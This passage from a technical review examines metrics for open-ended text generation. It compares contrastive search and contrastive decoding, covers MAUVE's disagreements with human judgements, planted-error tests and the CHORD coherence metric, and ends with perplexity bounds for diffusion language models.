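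Both methods try to avoid the loops of greedy decoding without choosing tokens at random, so the same opening always leads to the same continuation. Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, introduced contrastive search. It considers only the k most probable tokens and picks the token v with the highest value of

(1 − α) · p(v | text so far) − α · maxⱼ s(v, xⱼ)

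Here s is the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for the candidate v and an earlier token xⱼ, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The first term is the probability the model assigns to the candidate, and the second is a penalty based on the candidate's similarity to the closest earlier token. Setting α to 0 gives greedy decoding, and most of the experiments use 0.6.

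Contrastive decoding comes from Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*. It uses a large and a small model, on the theory that repetition and drifting off topic are more common in small models. It looks for tokens with a high value of

log p_large(v | text so far) − log p_small(v | text so far)

and considers only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the large model's top token. Without this cutoff, the difference rewards absurd choices. In one example, "NetMessage" had a probability of three in a billion under the large model but far less under the small one, so it had the highest score of any token. Removing the cutoff lowered the MAUVE score from 0.92 to 0.01.

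In the ship example, suppose an earlier sentence has already mentioned the harbour. With k = 3, α = 0.6 and invented values for the small model and the similarities, the scores are:

| Next token | Large model, % | Small model, % | Contrastive decoding | Highest similarity | Contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | 50 | 60 | −0.18 | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| storm | 25 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
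| night | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| fog | 8 | 4.5 | 0.58 | | not in top 3 |
| spoon | 2 | 0.5 | below cutoff | | not in top 3 |

For "harbour", contrastive search computes 0.4 · 0.50 − 0.6 · 0.90 = −0.34. It chooses "storm", which is less probable but also less like the earlier text. Contrastive decoding chooses "fog", because the large model favours it most strongly relative to the small one. "Spoon" would have scored 1.39, but its 2 percent is below the cutoff of 5 percent. (In practice, Li and colleagues use beam search to find a high total score over many tokens.)

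Contrastive search works only if the model's internal vectors differ enough between tokens. Su and Collier (2022) tested 38 models in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* and found that only the English GPT-2 Small and Medium lacked this property. In those two, every candidate gets nearly the same penalty, so contrastive search behaves like greedy decoding.

### The comparison by Su and Xu

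In *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, Su and Xu (2022) compared the two methods on news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories. They used GPT-2 XL to continue 32-token openings with each method, adding up to 256 tokens. Four native speakers compared the two continuations for 150 openings. The published percentages are consistent with 50 openings per domain, each judged by all four speakers, for a total of 600 judgements.

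The results below include nucleus sampling for comparison. MAUVE scores from here on are multiplied by 100, as in most of the papers in this section.

| Domain and method | MAUVE | Diversity | Coherence | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, contrastive search | 84.1 | 93.7 | −1.39 | 68.5% |
| News, contrastive decoding | 92.2 | 91.6 | −2.16 | 29.5% |
| News, nucleus | 89.5 | 93.5 | −2.61 | |
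| Wikipedia, contrastive search | 78.0 | 89.4 | −1.56 | 65.0% |
| Wikipedia, contrastive decoding | 91.5 | 88.0 | −2.19 | 33.0% |
| Wikipedia, nucleus | 86.5 | 92.2 | −3.03 | |
| Stories, contrastive search | 84.7 | 93.1 | −1.61 | 67.0% |
| Stories, contrastive decoding | 93.2 | 86.4 | −2.09 | 32.0% |
| Stories, nucleus | 91.5 | 94.5 | −3.02 | |

Diversity measures repetition within a text. It multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences, so a score of 100 means that no such sequence repeats. Coherence is the average log-probability per token that a separate model, OPT-2.7B, assigns to the generated text given the opening.

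Su and Xu concluded that MAUVE "does not accurately reflect human preferences" between decoding methods. When they varied k from 2 to 10, contrastive search still scored lower on MAUVE than every other method except greedy decoding. They suggested that future metrics should combine coherence and diversity, since contrastive search does well on both.

The coherence score is a transformation of generation perplexity. A score of −1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of about 4, and −2.61 to about 14. It therefore has the same weakness as perplexity, and greedy decoding gets the best coherence score on news, −0.47. Greedy decoding's diversity there is only 3.6, so a reader can detect the problem by checking both scores. But the scores don't establish how much diversity is worth giving up for more coherence, which matters when comparing nucleus sampling with contrastive decoding because each leads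 on a different score.

### Where MAUVE and people agreed

Li and colleagues had already compared contrastive decoding with nucleus sampling and with typical sampling, which favours tokens about as surprising as the average token drawn from the model's predictions. They ran both comparisons on two models, GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B, in the same three domains, for a total of 12. About 20 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying round judged which text was more fluent and which stayed closer to the topic. Contrastive decoding had the higher MAUVE score in all 12 comparisons, and the workers preferred it in all 12 for staying on topic and in 11 for fluency.

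This is good evidence for MAUVE, but every comparison includes contrastive decoding, so the 12 results largely repeat one finding. Li and colleagues also computed MAUVE for contrastive search, which scored between 75 and 87, but they left contrastive search out of the human evaluation. They chose nucleus sampling for comparison partly because it scored well on MAUVE. If MAUVE undervalues contrastive search, choosing methods this way keeps the human evaluation from revealing the error.

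MAUVE sometimes ranks contrastive search high. When Su and colleagues introduced the method, they fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia in three ways, one of which was designed to spread out the model's internal vectors. They generated text from each version with nucleus sampling and with contrastive search. Contrastive search came first on MAUVE with the spread-out model, at 94, and last with ordinary fine-tuning, at 18. MAUVE ranked the six combinations of model and decoding method in the same order as people's average fluency ratings did. The correlation between MAUVE's ranking and the ranking by people's coherence ratings is 0.77.

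Su and Collier compared contrastive search with nucleus sampling on web text from GPT-2 Large. The two methods had almost equal MAUVE scores, at 87.3 and 87.9, but five graders preferred contrastive search in 64.2 percent of comparisons and nucleus sampling in only 20.3 percent.

In each of these human evaluations, people preferred a method that the evaluation's own authors had developed. Yixuan Su is an author of all three papers that favour contrastive search, and Li and colleagues were testing their own method, contrastive decoding.

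### Was the human sample too small?

Su and Xu's result is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the study had only four graders and 150 openings. Over the three domains, graders preferred contrastive search in about 401 judgements and contrastive decoding in 189, with 10 ties. The four judgements of each pair are not independent, but even if they were counted as one, the preference would be more than four standard errors from an even split.

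The difference is also large compared with those in the 2021 study. On that study's Bradley–Terry scale, a preference of about two to one corresponds to roughly 75 points, while the best and worst of its eight GPT-2 settings were 46.5 points apart. The graders differed from the 2021 crowdworkers, so the scales aren't strictly comparable. Still, MAUVE's errors in 2021 involved pairs that people could hardly separate, whereas here people clearly preferred one method.

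Chance can't rule out a shared taste among the four graders. More openings would not remove this, only more graders.

### Likeness to human text and preferred quality

MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated text resembles human text, so it could disagree with people simply because they were judging quality. The graders' instructions only partly support this explanation. Su and Xu told graders to consider coherence, fluency and informativeness, which are aspects of quality, but asked them to judge resemblance by choosing the text a person was more likely to have written.

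Predictability is better evidence. Li and colleagues report that human-written Wikipedia text has an average log-probability of −3.20 per token under their large model. Garcés Arias found an average of about −3.2 for nearly 10,000 human texts of several kinds under OPT-2.7B, using a slightly different averaging method. Contrastive search scored −1.56 on Wikipedia, which is a perplexity of about 5, compared with about 25 for human text. Its text is therefore far more predictable than human writing, and a metric of similarity to human text should penalise it. This also helps explain why the classifiers in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, which used only predictability and repetition, could detect text from contrastive search with k = 10 and α = 0.6.

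People may still prefer predictable text from a model, because a model's surprising tokens are often mistakes, while a person's usually carry information. When Su and Collier's graders compared contrastive search with human text, they judged the two equal in 57.9 percent of pairs and split almost evenly on the rest. Someone comparing two continuations of one opening can't see that a whole collection is too predictable, just as the raters in the HUSE experiments couldn't see a loss of diversity.

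Predictability can't be the only property behind MAUVE's ranking, however. Text from contrastive decoding, at −2.19, is also more predictable than human text, while text from nucleus sampling, at −3.03, is close to human text in predictability. MAUVE still ranks contrastive decoding above nucleus sampling.

Contrastive search might also produce too narrow a range of texts across different openings. The diversity score doesn't test this because it measures repetition within each text. A recall score based on embeddings would be a more direct test.

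### The effect of text length

Su and Xu computed MAUVE on only the first 128 tokens of each generated text, following Li and colleagues, although the texts could be twice as long. MAUVE's developers recommend at least 256. Contrastive decoding sometimes falls into repetitive loops late in a text. In one of Su and Xu's examples, about a battle in Korea, most of the second half consists of the words "company" and "platoon". The graders could see such loops, but loops that started after token 128 could not affect the MAUVE score. This might explain part of the preference for contrastive search over contrastive decoding, but not its large lead over nucleus sampling, which rarely produces loops.

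Garces Arias, Rodemann and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Search*, tested how much the cut affects MAUVE. Their method changes k and α at every step. When the model is more uncertain about the next token than it has typically been so far, the method considers more candidates and penalises similarity more heavily. For the length test, they compared ordinary contrastive search with a version that keeps k at 5 and adapts only α. The table shows the adaptive version's MAUVE score minus the ordinary version's:

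| Cut after | News | Wikipedia | Stories | Wikipedia texts, ordinary / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | −1.63 | +4.05 | +2.82 | 1,296 / 1,314 |
| 96 tokens | +7.02 | +4.21 | −4.16 | 1,280 / 1,314 |
| 128 tokens | +1.25 | +1.85 | +0.75 | 1,250 / 1,301 |
| 160 tokens | +0.92 | +10.87 | +0.09 | 845 / 889 |
| 192 tokens | +1.87 | −6.05 | +3.95 | 529 / 564 |

On Wikipedia, the adaptive version leads ordinary contrastive search by almost 11 points at 160 tokens and trails it by 6 at 192, while the ordinary version's MAUVE score rises from 69.7 to 81.5. The samples shrink at longer cutoffs, apparently because texts that end earlier drop out, and the two methods lose different numbers of texts. A true divergence between the same two distributions can't shrink as the texts get longer, so the rise must come from the changing sample, sampling error, or the encoder and clustering.

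On news, the difference changes by almost 9 points between 64 and 96 tokens, even with more than 1,900 texts from each method, so small samples are not the whole problem. A researcher could reverse the ranking by cutting the texts at a different length.

These swings are about as large as the 8-to-13-point gaps between contrastive search and contrastive decoding in Su and Xu's results. But the swings go in both directions, while contrastive search scored lower than contrastive decoding in all three domains, and also with OPT-13B in Li and colleagues' tests. Length and sampling error can make such a gap look larger or smaller, but probably don't account for all of it.

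*Adaptive Contrastive Search* also includes DoubleExp, a method built to show that MAUVE scores can conflict with human judgements. It pushes α towards 0 or 1, so it switches between almost greedy decoding and relying almost entirely on the similarity penalty. DoubleExp scored higher on MAUVE than contrastive search with k = 10 in every domain, by 3.1 points on news, 6.1 on Wikipedia and 0.7 on stories. Five native speakers judged 240 pairs of texts and more often found contrastive search more coherent in every domain, by 56 to 10 percent on news, 34 to 20 on Wikipedia and 49 to 20 on stories. They called the remaining pairs similar. As in the comparison with contrastive decoding, people preferred the more predictable text, here contrastive search's in all three domains, even though MAUVE gave it the lower score. Because Garces Arias and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a disagreement,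 it doesn't show how common such disagreements are.

### A newer model and a different human ranking

Garcés Arias's 2026 analysis also has MAUVE scores for the 250 rated Qwen2.5-7B texts, 50 from each decoding method. Here they are beside the average ratings:

| Decoding method | MAUVE | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.9 | 32.1 | 2.42 |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 10.1 | 2.00 |
| Contrastive search, k = 10, α = 0.6 | 9.2 | 2.30 |
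| Top-k, k = 50 | 5.2 | 2.54 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 2.3 | 2.69 |

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.7. The raters ranked nucleus sampling first among the machine methods, but it comes last by MAUVE score. This disagreement is almost no evidence against MAUVE, because each score compares only 50 human texts with 50 generated ones, when the recommended minimum is 1,000. The scored texts also included the openings and the labels that marked the prompt and the continuation. Garcés Arias therefore treats the scores as descriptive context.

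In the ratings, which are more informative, contrastive search comes fourth of five, below all three sampling methods, whereas graders in 2022 clearly preferred it to nucleus sampling. A newer model may make fewer mistakes when it samples, which would remove much of contrastive search's advantage, but the study didn't test this. The settings and raters also differ from those of 2022. The two raters agreed only modestly, with a weighted κ of 0.324 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings show that the preference for contrastive search is not universal, but they don't support a confident ranking of the five methods.

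### Evaluating decoding by several criteria

If people want text that is both coherent and varied, a single measure of likeness to human text may be the wrong target. In *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2024) instead scored each text on coherence, diversity and generation perplexity. They used six models with 59 decoding configurations each, or 354 settings in total, as in *The Truncation Blind Spot*. They left out MAUVE because it scores whole collections of texts, and their methods need a score for each text.

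One approach counts a setting as better on a given opening only if at least one metric favours it and none favours its rival. Very few of the almost 125,000 comparisons between settings had a clear winner, usually because the metrics contradicted each other or showed no difference. An extended Bradley–Terry model can still rank all the settings in a single order, and it put several contrastive search configurations of Mistral 7B at the top. But when Garces Arias and colleagues used a method that allows for ties and contradictions to compare four of these configurations, the best-supported result was that none ranked above another.

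Their other approach, Q*Text, combines the three metrics into one score:

Q*Text = Σ wᵢ Mᵢ exp(−aᵢ (Mᵢ − μᵢ)²) / Σ wᵢ

Each Mᵢ is a metric rescaled to 0–1, where higher is better, and wᵢ is its weight. The exponential lowers the score when a metric is far from its target μᵢ, so extremely repetitive or extremely random text can't score well. They fitted the weights, targets and penalty strengths to human ratings. On the 250 Qwen texts, Garcés Arias used a version with no fitting. It correlated with the ratings at 0.612, compared with 0.511 for diversity alone. This gives some support to Su and Xu's suggestion of combining criteria, although the confidence intervals overlap.

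Q*Text still does not detect factual errors. Given an opening about Headlam, an Australian air force officer, GPT-2 XL with contrastive search wrote that he served at a US Army headquarters in Kansas. This continuation scored 86.7 out of 100, almost the same as the human continuation's 87.3.

*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) combines Q*Text with the two human ratings of the Qwen texts without choosing weights. It uses the size of differences in Q*Text but only the order of the ratings, because the step from 2 to 3 may not mean the same as the step from 4 to 5. One method dominates another if it does at least as well on average under every scoring rule consistent with this information. If one method has better Q*Text scores and another has better ratings, some rules will favour each, so neither dominates. The analysis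 keeps every method that no other strictly dominates. Human text remained in this group when compared with the five decoding methods.

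## Planted errors and the 2026 re-scoring of the GPT-2 judgements

When MAUVE scores conflict with human judgements, as they did over contrastive search, it is hard to tell which are wrong. Planted errors avoid this problem. Researchers damage human text in a known way, such as by shuffling words or adding contradictions, and check whether the metric's score gets worse. They need no judges, because the damaged text is worse than the original by construction.

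*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ran such tests on a wide range of metrics. For open-ended generation, the tests used 2,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens. Half served as the human reference, and the other half stood in for generated text. Before any text was damaged, the MAUVE score between the two halves was about 0.96. (Using the same paragraphs on both sides would have given exactly 1, and MAUVE would have passed every test because any change could only lower the score.) A metric fails a test if damaged text scores no worse than undamaged text, or if heavier damage scores no worse than lighter damage.

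### Ten wrong tokens

In one test, He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens, about 4 percent of each text, with random tokens. In another, they shuffled the ten tokens in place. They computed MAUVE with GPT-2 Large (the default encoder), RoBERTa, and ELECTRA, which was trained to spot tokens substituted by another model.

| Damage | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.966 |
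| Random tokens at the start | 0.949 | 0.037 | 0.025 |
| Random tokens in the middle | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Random tokens at the end | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.010 |
| Shuffled tokens at the start | 0.916 | 0.342 | 0.044 |
| Shuffled tokens in the middle | 0.943 | 0.603 | 0.164 |
| Shuffled tokens at the end | 0.020 | 0.242 | 0.041 |

When MAUVE uses GPT-2 embeddings, ten random tokens at the start of a text lower the score by about 1 percent, while ten at the end lower it almost to the minimum. This happens because MAUVE uses only the last token's embedding, which in GPT-2 depends mostly on the words just before it. In two sample texts, He and colleagues found that GPT-2 relied mainly on nearby tokens, while RoBERTa relied heavily on particular tokens regardless of their position.

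RoBERTa and ELECTRA detect the errors in every position, but their scores are hardly proportionate to the errors. Ten random tokens in an otherwise human text lower the score to about 0.03, close to the range that greedy decoding's endlessly looping text received in 2021. The pass-or-fail rule checks only that a score falls, not whether the size of the drop is reasonable.

### Sentence order, truncation and articles

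He and colleagues also swapped pairs of sentences within each paragraph, leaving the last sentence in place. The paragraphs had seven or eight sentences, so several swaps left the events badly out of order. MAUVE passed this test with ELECTRA but failed it with GPT-2 and RoBERTa, although its scores with those two models dropped sharply when the researchers swapped units other than whole sentences.

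The MAUVE score with GPT-2 fell at the lightest cut to the ends of texts and stayed about the same at heavier cuts. The undamaged paragraphs all ended with a complete sentence, so even a light cut changed how the texts ended. The score probably reflected that change rather than the amount of missing text.

The encoder also determines how much grammatical errors affect the score. Missing articles hardly affected the GPT-2 clusters of Pimentel et al., but they lowered MAUVE scores computed with ELECTRA much more than the other metrics' scores. He et al. suggest that the ELECTRA version of MAUVE needs further calibration.

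Their tests also showed that a scorer can give unduly low perplexity to text from a model built on the same base. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 further on Wikipedia, then scored the output with ordinary GPT-2 models. GPT-2 Small gave the small model's text the lowest perplexity, 21.1, compared with 24.4 for both larger models. GPT-2 Medium likewise gave the medium model's text the lowest perplexity. OPT-2.7B, a scorer from another family, ranked the three by size.

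Passing such tests doesn't make a metric good overall. He et al. note that BLEU passed all their translation tests, although newer metrics that failed some of the tests agree better with human raters.

### How CHORD represents a text

Liu and colleagues built CHORD (Coherence-aware Hidden-state Open-generation Reference Distance) to detect incoherence that MAUVE's usual encoders miss. It puts each text in quotation marks inside a prompt, followed by the words "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word:". The encoder is Qwen3.5-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, used without further training.

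The prompt leads the model to sum up the text in one word, but CHORD never uses that word. It takes the model's internal vector of 5,120 numbers at the last token of the prompt, from the third-to-last layer. Because the prompt continues after the text, this vector depends less on the text's final words. CHORD then computes the squared MMD between the human and generated vectors with a Gaussian kernel, whose bandwidth comes from a separate set of human texts and stays fixed for all comparisons. Lower scores are better.

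On one high-end GPU, the large encoder took 46.5 seconds and 54 gigabytes of memory to encode 500 texts, compared with about 2 seconds and 5 gigabytes for GPT-2 Large. Liu and colleagues therefore trained two smaller models to imitate the large encoder's vectors, and the larger of these took 5.3 seconds.

### Nine kinds of damage and a harmless paraphrase

To test CHORD, Liu and colleagues took 500 human texts from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit and damaged them in nine ways:

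| Damage | Change to the text |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | A sentence now conflicts with another one |
| Causal reversal | A cause and its effect change places |
| Broken transition | A sentence no longer fits what came before |
| Topic drift | A sentence moves to an unrelated subject |
| Sentence permutation | Sentences change places |
| Word shuffle | Words change places within sentences |
| Repetition | Some sentences appear twice |
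| Diffusion mix | Sentences by diffusion language models replace some of the originals |
| Document mix | Sentences from unrelated human texts replace some of the originals |

Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, made the first four kinds of change, rewriting one, two or three sentences per text. Simple rules produced the other five, at several levels of severity. As a control, Qwen3-30B-A3B also paraphrased one to three sentences of each text without changing their meaning. A coherence metric's score should change more for the damaged texts than for the paraphrased ones.

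Since the metrics use different scales, Liu and colleagues standardised them. For each metric, they drew two separate sets of human texts 200 times and computed the distance between them. With μ₀ as the mean of these distances, σ₀ as their standard deviation and s as the distance for the damaged texts, the standardised score is

z = (s − μ₀) / σ₀

If two human sets differ by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a damaged set that differs by 0.30 has a z of 10. Liu and colleagues then subtracted the z of the heaviest paraphrase from that of the damaged text. They recomputed this difference on 200 random resamples of the 500 texts and counted damage as detected only if the 95 percent interval lay entirely above zero. A metric that responds equally to any rewriting is therefore not counted as detecting damage.

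These are the standardised scores for the heaviest damage of each kind. The MAUVE scores use the frontier integral because the usual score bunches up near zero when the gap is large.

| Damage | Generation perplexity | MAUVE, GPT-2 | MAUVE, ELECTRA | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 1.1 | 27.6 | 2.6 | 84.3 |
| Causal reversal | 0.8 | 23.1 | 3.0 | 25.6 |
| Broken transition | 0.5 | 21.0 | 3.7 | 331 |
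| Topic drift | 1.8 | 18.9 | 2.4 | 79.7 |
| Sentence permutation | 7.4 | 24.5 | 13.7 | 358 |
| Word shuffle | 46.9 | 1.1 | 72.5 | 740 |
| Repetition | 62.4 | 56.5 | 89.7 | 857 |
| Diffusion mix | 62.4 | 35.8 | 81.2 | 1,150 |
| Document mix | 35.9 | 44.9 | 76.2 | 1,082 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 27.3 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

CHORD detects all nine kinds of damage. Generation perplexity and MAUVE with ELECTRA each detect the last five, and MAUVE with GPT-2 detects only the last three. Of the 40 combinations of damage and severity, CHORD detects 38, MAUVE with ELECTRA detects 24, and MAUVE with GPT-2 detects 8.

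With GPT-2, MAUVE's score is almost the same for contradictions (27.6) as for paraphrases (27.3). Both scores may be high because all the texts that the language model edited share some incidental feature, such as formatting, that GPT-2's last-token embedding picks up. The score is about the same whether the language model paraphrases one sentence (27.8) or three (27.3), while shuffling the words within every sentence gives only 1.1. If a shared feature does raise the scores, the paraphrase score is too high a baseline for this version of MAUVE, and sentence permutation, at 24.5, might have counted as detected with a cleaner control. The comparison would still give no sign that MAUVE responds to the contradictions themselves.

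### Encoder, prompt or distance

CHORD differs from MAUVE in both its encoder and its distance. To measure the effect of each, Liu and colleagues combined four encoders (Qwen with the coherence prompt, GPT-2, ELECTRA and BERT) with four distances (MMD, energy distance, Fréchet distance and MAUVE's comparison of cluster histograms). Changing the encoder had a much larger effect than changing the distance. GPT-2 with CHORD's distance detected three of the nine kinds of damage, while Qwen with MAUVE's histograms detected all nine. MMD's main advantages were that it needed fewer texts to detect contradictions and varied less between samples.

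In these 16 combinations, however, "encoder" covers several things at once. Qwen3.5-27B is about 35 times the size of GPT-2 Large, and only Qwen received the prompt. A further experiment kept MMD as the distance and varied the way of obtaining each text's vector. The table shows how many of the 40 damaged collections each version detected:

| Vector | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
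| Coherence prompt | 8 | 2 | 38 |
| Prompt that doesn't mention coherence | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Last token, no prompt | 8 | 2 | 29 |
| Average over all tokens, no prompt | 24 | 18 | 26 |

Using the last token, Qwen detects 29 collections without a prompt and 38 with the coherence prompt, so the prompt adds only nine. For GPT-2 Large, averaging over all tokens instead of using the last one raises the number from 8 to 24, close to the 26 that Qwen detects with averaging. Much of MAUVE's insensitivity with GPT-2 may therefore come from its use of the last token rather than from limits on what GPT-2 can represent.

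The prompt also makes the position of an error matter less. Liu and colleagues inserted one off-topic sentence near the start, in the middle or near the end of each text, then encoded the texts with a smaller Qwen model. Without a prompt, the last-token vector responded 16.4 times as strongly to a sentence near the end as to one near the start. With the coherence prompt, the ratio was 1.7.

### Objections to the error suite

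A Qwen model wrote four of the nine kinds of error, and CHORD's encoder is also a Qwen model, so CHORD could be detecting the editor's style instead of the incoherence. Liu and colleagues repeated the edits with a model from another developer, Mistral, and CHORD detected 11 of the 12 combinations, compared with 10 of 12 for the original editor. This rules out a trait peculiar to Qwen, but not one common to machine editing. The document mix is better evidence against the style explanation, because it contains only human sentences and still scores 1,082.

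The planted errors may also be cruder than those that models make. In one published example of a broken transition, the editor appended "but the moon is made of green cheese" to a sentence about a suicide. The example of causal reversal turns an offer to opt out into an offer to opt in, which reverses the meaning but involves no cause and effect. A high score on such edits doesn't show how well CHORD detects a subtle inconsistency between statements several paragraphs apart.

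Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the suite around the property CHORD targets. All nine kinds of damage affect individual texts, which makes them Type I errors. None reduces the variety of the whole collection, as removing entire topics would, so the suite does not test whether CHORD detects Type II errors.

A simpler method also detected all nine kinds of error at the highest severity. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-27B to rate each text from 0 to 10 for consistency, flow and overall quality, then took the difference in average ratings. CHORD is more sensitive than this method, but it also responds more strongly to harmless rewriting. Contradictions scored 84.3 with CHORD and 16.2 with the ratings, while the harmless paraphrase scored 6.0 and 0.3. Unlike ratings of individual texts, a distance between collections can in principle also detect a lack of variety between texts.

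CHORD's score, too, reflects more than coherence. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a collection of safe chatbot answers with unsafe ones. CHORD detected the change even with the coherence prompt, so a large distance may reflect a difference in content rather than a lack of coherence.

### The 2021 judgements, scored again

Planted errors show which flaws a metric can detect, but not whether its rankings match people's preferences. For that, Liu and colleagues returned to Pillutla and colleagues' 2021 human comparisons of eight GPT-2 settings. They scored the texts that the crowdworkers had actually read, and obtained these Spearman correlations with the human rankings:

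| Metric | Human-like | Sensible | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Fréchet distance, BERT | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MMD, MiniLM | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MAUVE, ELECTRA | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Generation perplexity | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Unigram entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| MAUVE, GPT-2 | −0.21 | −0.19 | 0.00 |

MiniLM is a small general-purpose sentence encoder. In 2021, MAUVE with GPT-2 had reached a correlation of 0.952 on the human-like question. Its new correlation is −0.21, which a metric with no useful information might produce, because random orderings of eight settings have correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.38. The negative value therefore doesn't show that the metric ranks settings backwards.

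The original result was not a fluke. He and colleagues generated new texts from the eight settings in 2022, scored them with the released code and got 0.952 again. Pimentel and colleagues' cluster-based scores, from 5,000 new texts per setting, also agreed well with the same judgements that year. The difference must come from how Liu and colleagues computed the score in 2026, and they changed several things at once:

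| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts per setting | 5,000 | 512 |
| Length | up to 1,024 tokens | 256 tokens |
| Clusters | 500 | about 51 |
| Human reference | Continuations of the same openings | Other web texts |

One clear advantage of the 2026 version is that the metric and the crowdworkers judged the same texts. But this limited the scoring to the released data, which contained only 578 to 606 different texts for each setting.

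### Why MAUVE's correlation collapsed

Liu and colleagues attribute the low correlation to MAUVE's sensitivity to text length. Their evidence comes from a separate experiment, in which the models wrote web text without an opening. They cut the texts at the last complete sentence within each limit and averaged MAUVE over ten sets of 500 texts:

| Limit in tokens | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
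| Human text | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 Medium, nucleus | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, nucleus | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

For GPT-2 Large, the score fell to 0.58 at 384 tokens, then jumped to 0.83 at 512. A true divergence would not jump like this. Part of the reason may be that most texts were about 490 tokens long, so nearly all lost their endings at 384 tokens but few did at 512. The change in length also affected rankings. ELF-L, a model related to diffusion models, scored above both GPT-2 models up to 384 tokens, but at 512 its score dropped from 0.73 to 0.06.

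Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. At every length limit, MAUVE ranks GPT-2 Medium above GPT-2 Large, while the crowdworkers in 2021 and CHORD in this experiment ranked Large higher. Texts of 256 tokens can also be long enough with another encoder. In 2021, Pillutla and colleagues cut texts to that length for RoBERTa, and their published scores correlate at 0.929 with the human-like ranking.

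Sample size probably matters too. With sets of 500 texts, the MAUVE scores of the two GPT-2 models varied with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. In 2021, six of the eight judged settings had scored between 0.845 and 0.940, so noise of this size could easily change their order.

But changes among these six could not by themselves make the correlation negative. The other two settings, GPT-2 Small and Medium with ancestral sampling, came last by a wide margin in 2021, both on MAUVE and in the crowdworkers' judgements. If they had stayed in the last two places, the correlation would be at least 0.14 even with the other six in exactly reverse order. So at least one of them must have moved up, which means MAUVE did not capture even the largest difference between the settings.

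That difference was still present in the texts, since MAUVE reached 0.90 on them with ELECTRA, using the same number of clusters and the same human reference. Liu and colleagues averaged ELECTRA's embeddings over all tokens but took GPT-2's from the last token only. When a text stops abruptly after 256 tokens, the last-token embedding may reflect little more than the words just before the cut. Given how much averaging improved GPT-2 Large on the planted errors, the use of last-token embeddings is the most plausible main cause, with the small sample making the problem worse. A direct test would score the same texts with averaged GPT-2 embeddings, and score 5,000 texts cut to 256 tokens with the usual last-token embeddings.

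### How much CHORD's 0.98 adds

CHORD orders 27 of the 28 pairs of settings as the crowdworkers did on each of the human-like and sensible questions. Its correlations match, to three decimal places, those that He and colleagues reported in 2022 for an older metric, MAUVE, with ELECTRA embeddings. Both metrics reached 0.976 on the human-like and sensible questions and 0.857 on the interesting one.

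The lead over the other metrics in the 2026 table is also small. With eight settings to rank, the difference between 0.98 and Fréchet distance's 0.95 amounts to one more pair of adjacent settings in the wrong order, which is well within the uncertainty of the human ranking.

CHORD's correlations with human judgements were the same for three different wordings of its coherence prompt, although the wording changed how strongly it responded to planted errors. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular wording, but it also shows that the human test is coarse, since versions of a metric with different sensitivity to errors can get exactly the same result. The eight settings all use GPT-2 models from 2019, and they differ enough in model size and decoding that generation perplexity reaches a correlation of 0.88. CHORD's advantage over metrics that need less computation therefore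 rests mainly on its detection of contradictions and causal reversals. Liu and colleagues call for tests on stronger models and other kinds of text.

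## Diffusion language models: different metrics, different rankings

All eight settings in the 2021 human study used left-to-right models, for which researchers can compute test-set perplexity exactly as long as they don't truncate the models' next-word distributions. Researchers usually can't compute it exactly for diffusion language models, so comparisons between these models depend almost entirely on metrics computed from samples.

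### Why bounds on perplexity can't rank the models

Discrete diffusion models, such as SEDD, MDLM and Duo, start from masked or random tokens and replace them over many steps. Continuous ones, such as Plaid, LangFlow, ELF and CoBit, refine lists of numbers and convert them into tokens at the end. Instead of an exact perplexity, developers of both kinds compute an upper bound on the average surprise per token of human text:

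bound = true value + gap, where the gap is never negative

The gap between the bound and the true value differs between models, and its size is generally unknown. Suppose model A has a bound of 3.10 nats per token and model B one of 3.20, which correspond to perplexities of 22.2 and 24.5. If the gaps are 0.02 and 0.20, the true perplexities are 21.8 and 20.1, so B is better. Jiang and colleagues prove that the same pair of bounds can occur whichever model is better. Pynadath and colleagues also consider such comparisons unreliable when the models have different internal structures.

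If a diffusion model's upper bound is lower than a left-to-right model's exact value, the diffusion model predicts human text better. A higher bound doesn't settle which model is better, because the diffusion model's exact value could still be lower. Even an exact value wouldn't describe the text users get, which also depends on the number of refinement steps, the temperature and the stopping rule.

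### Gradient Moment

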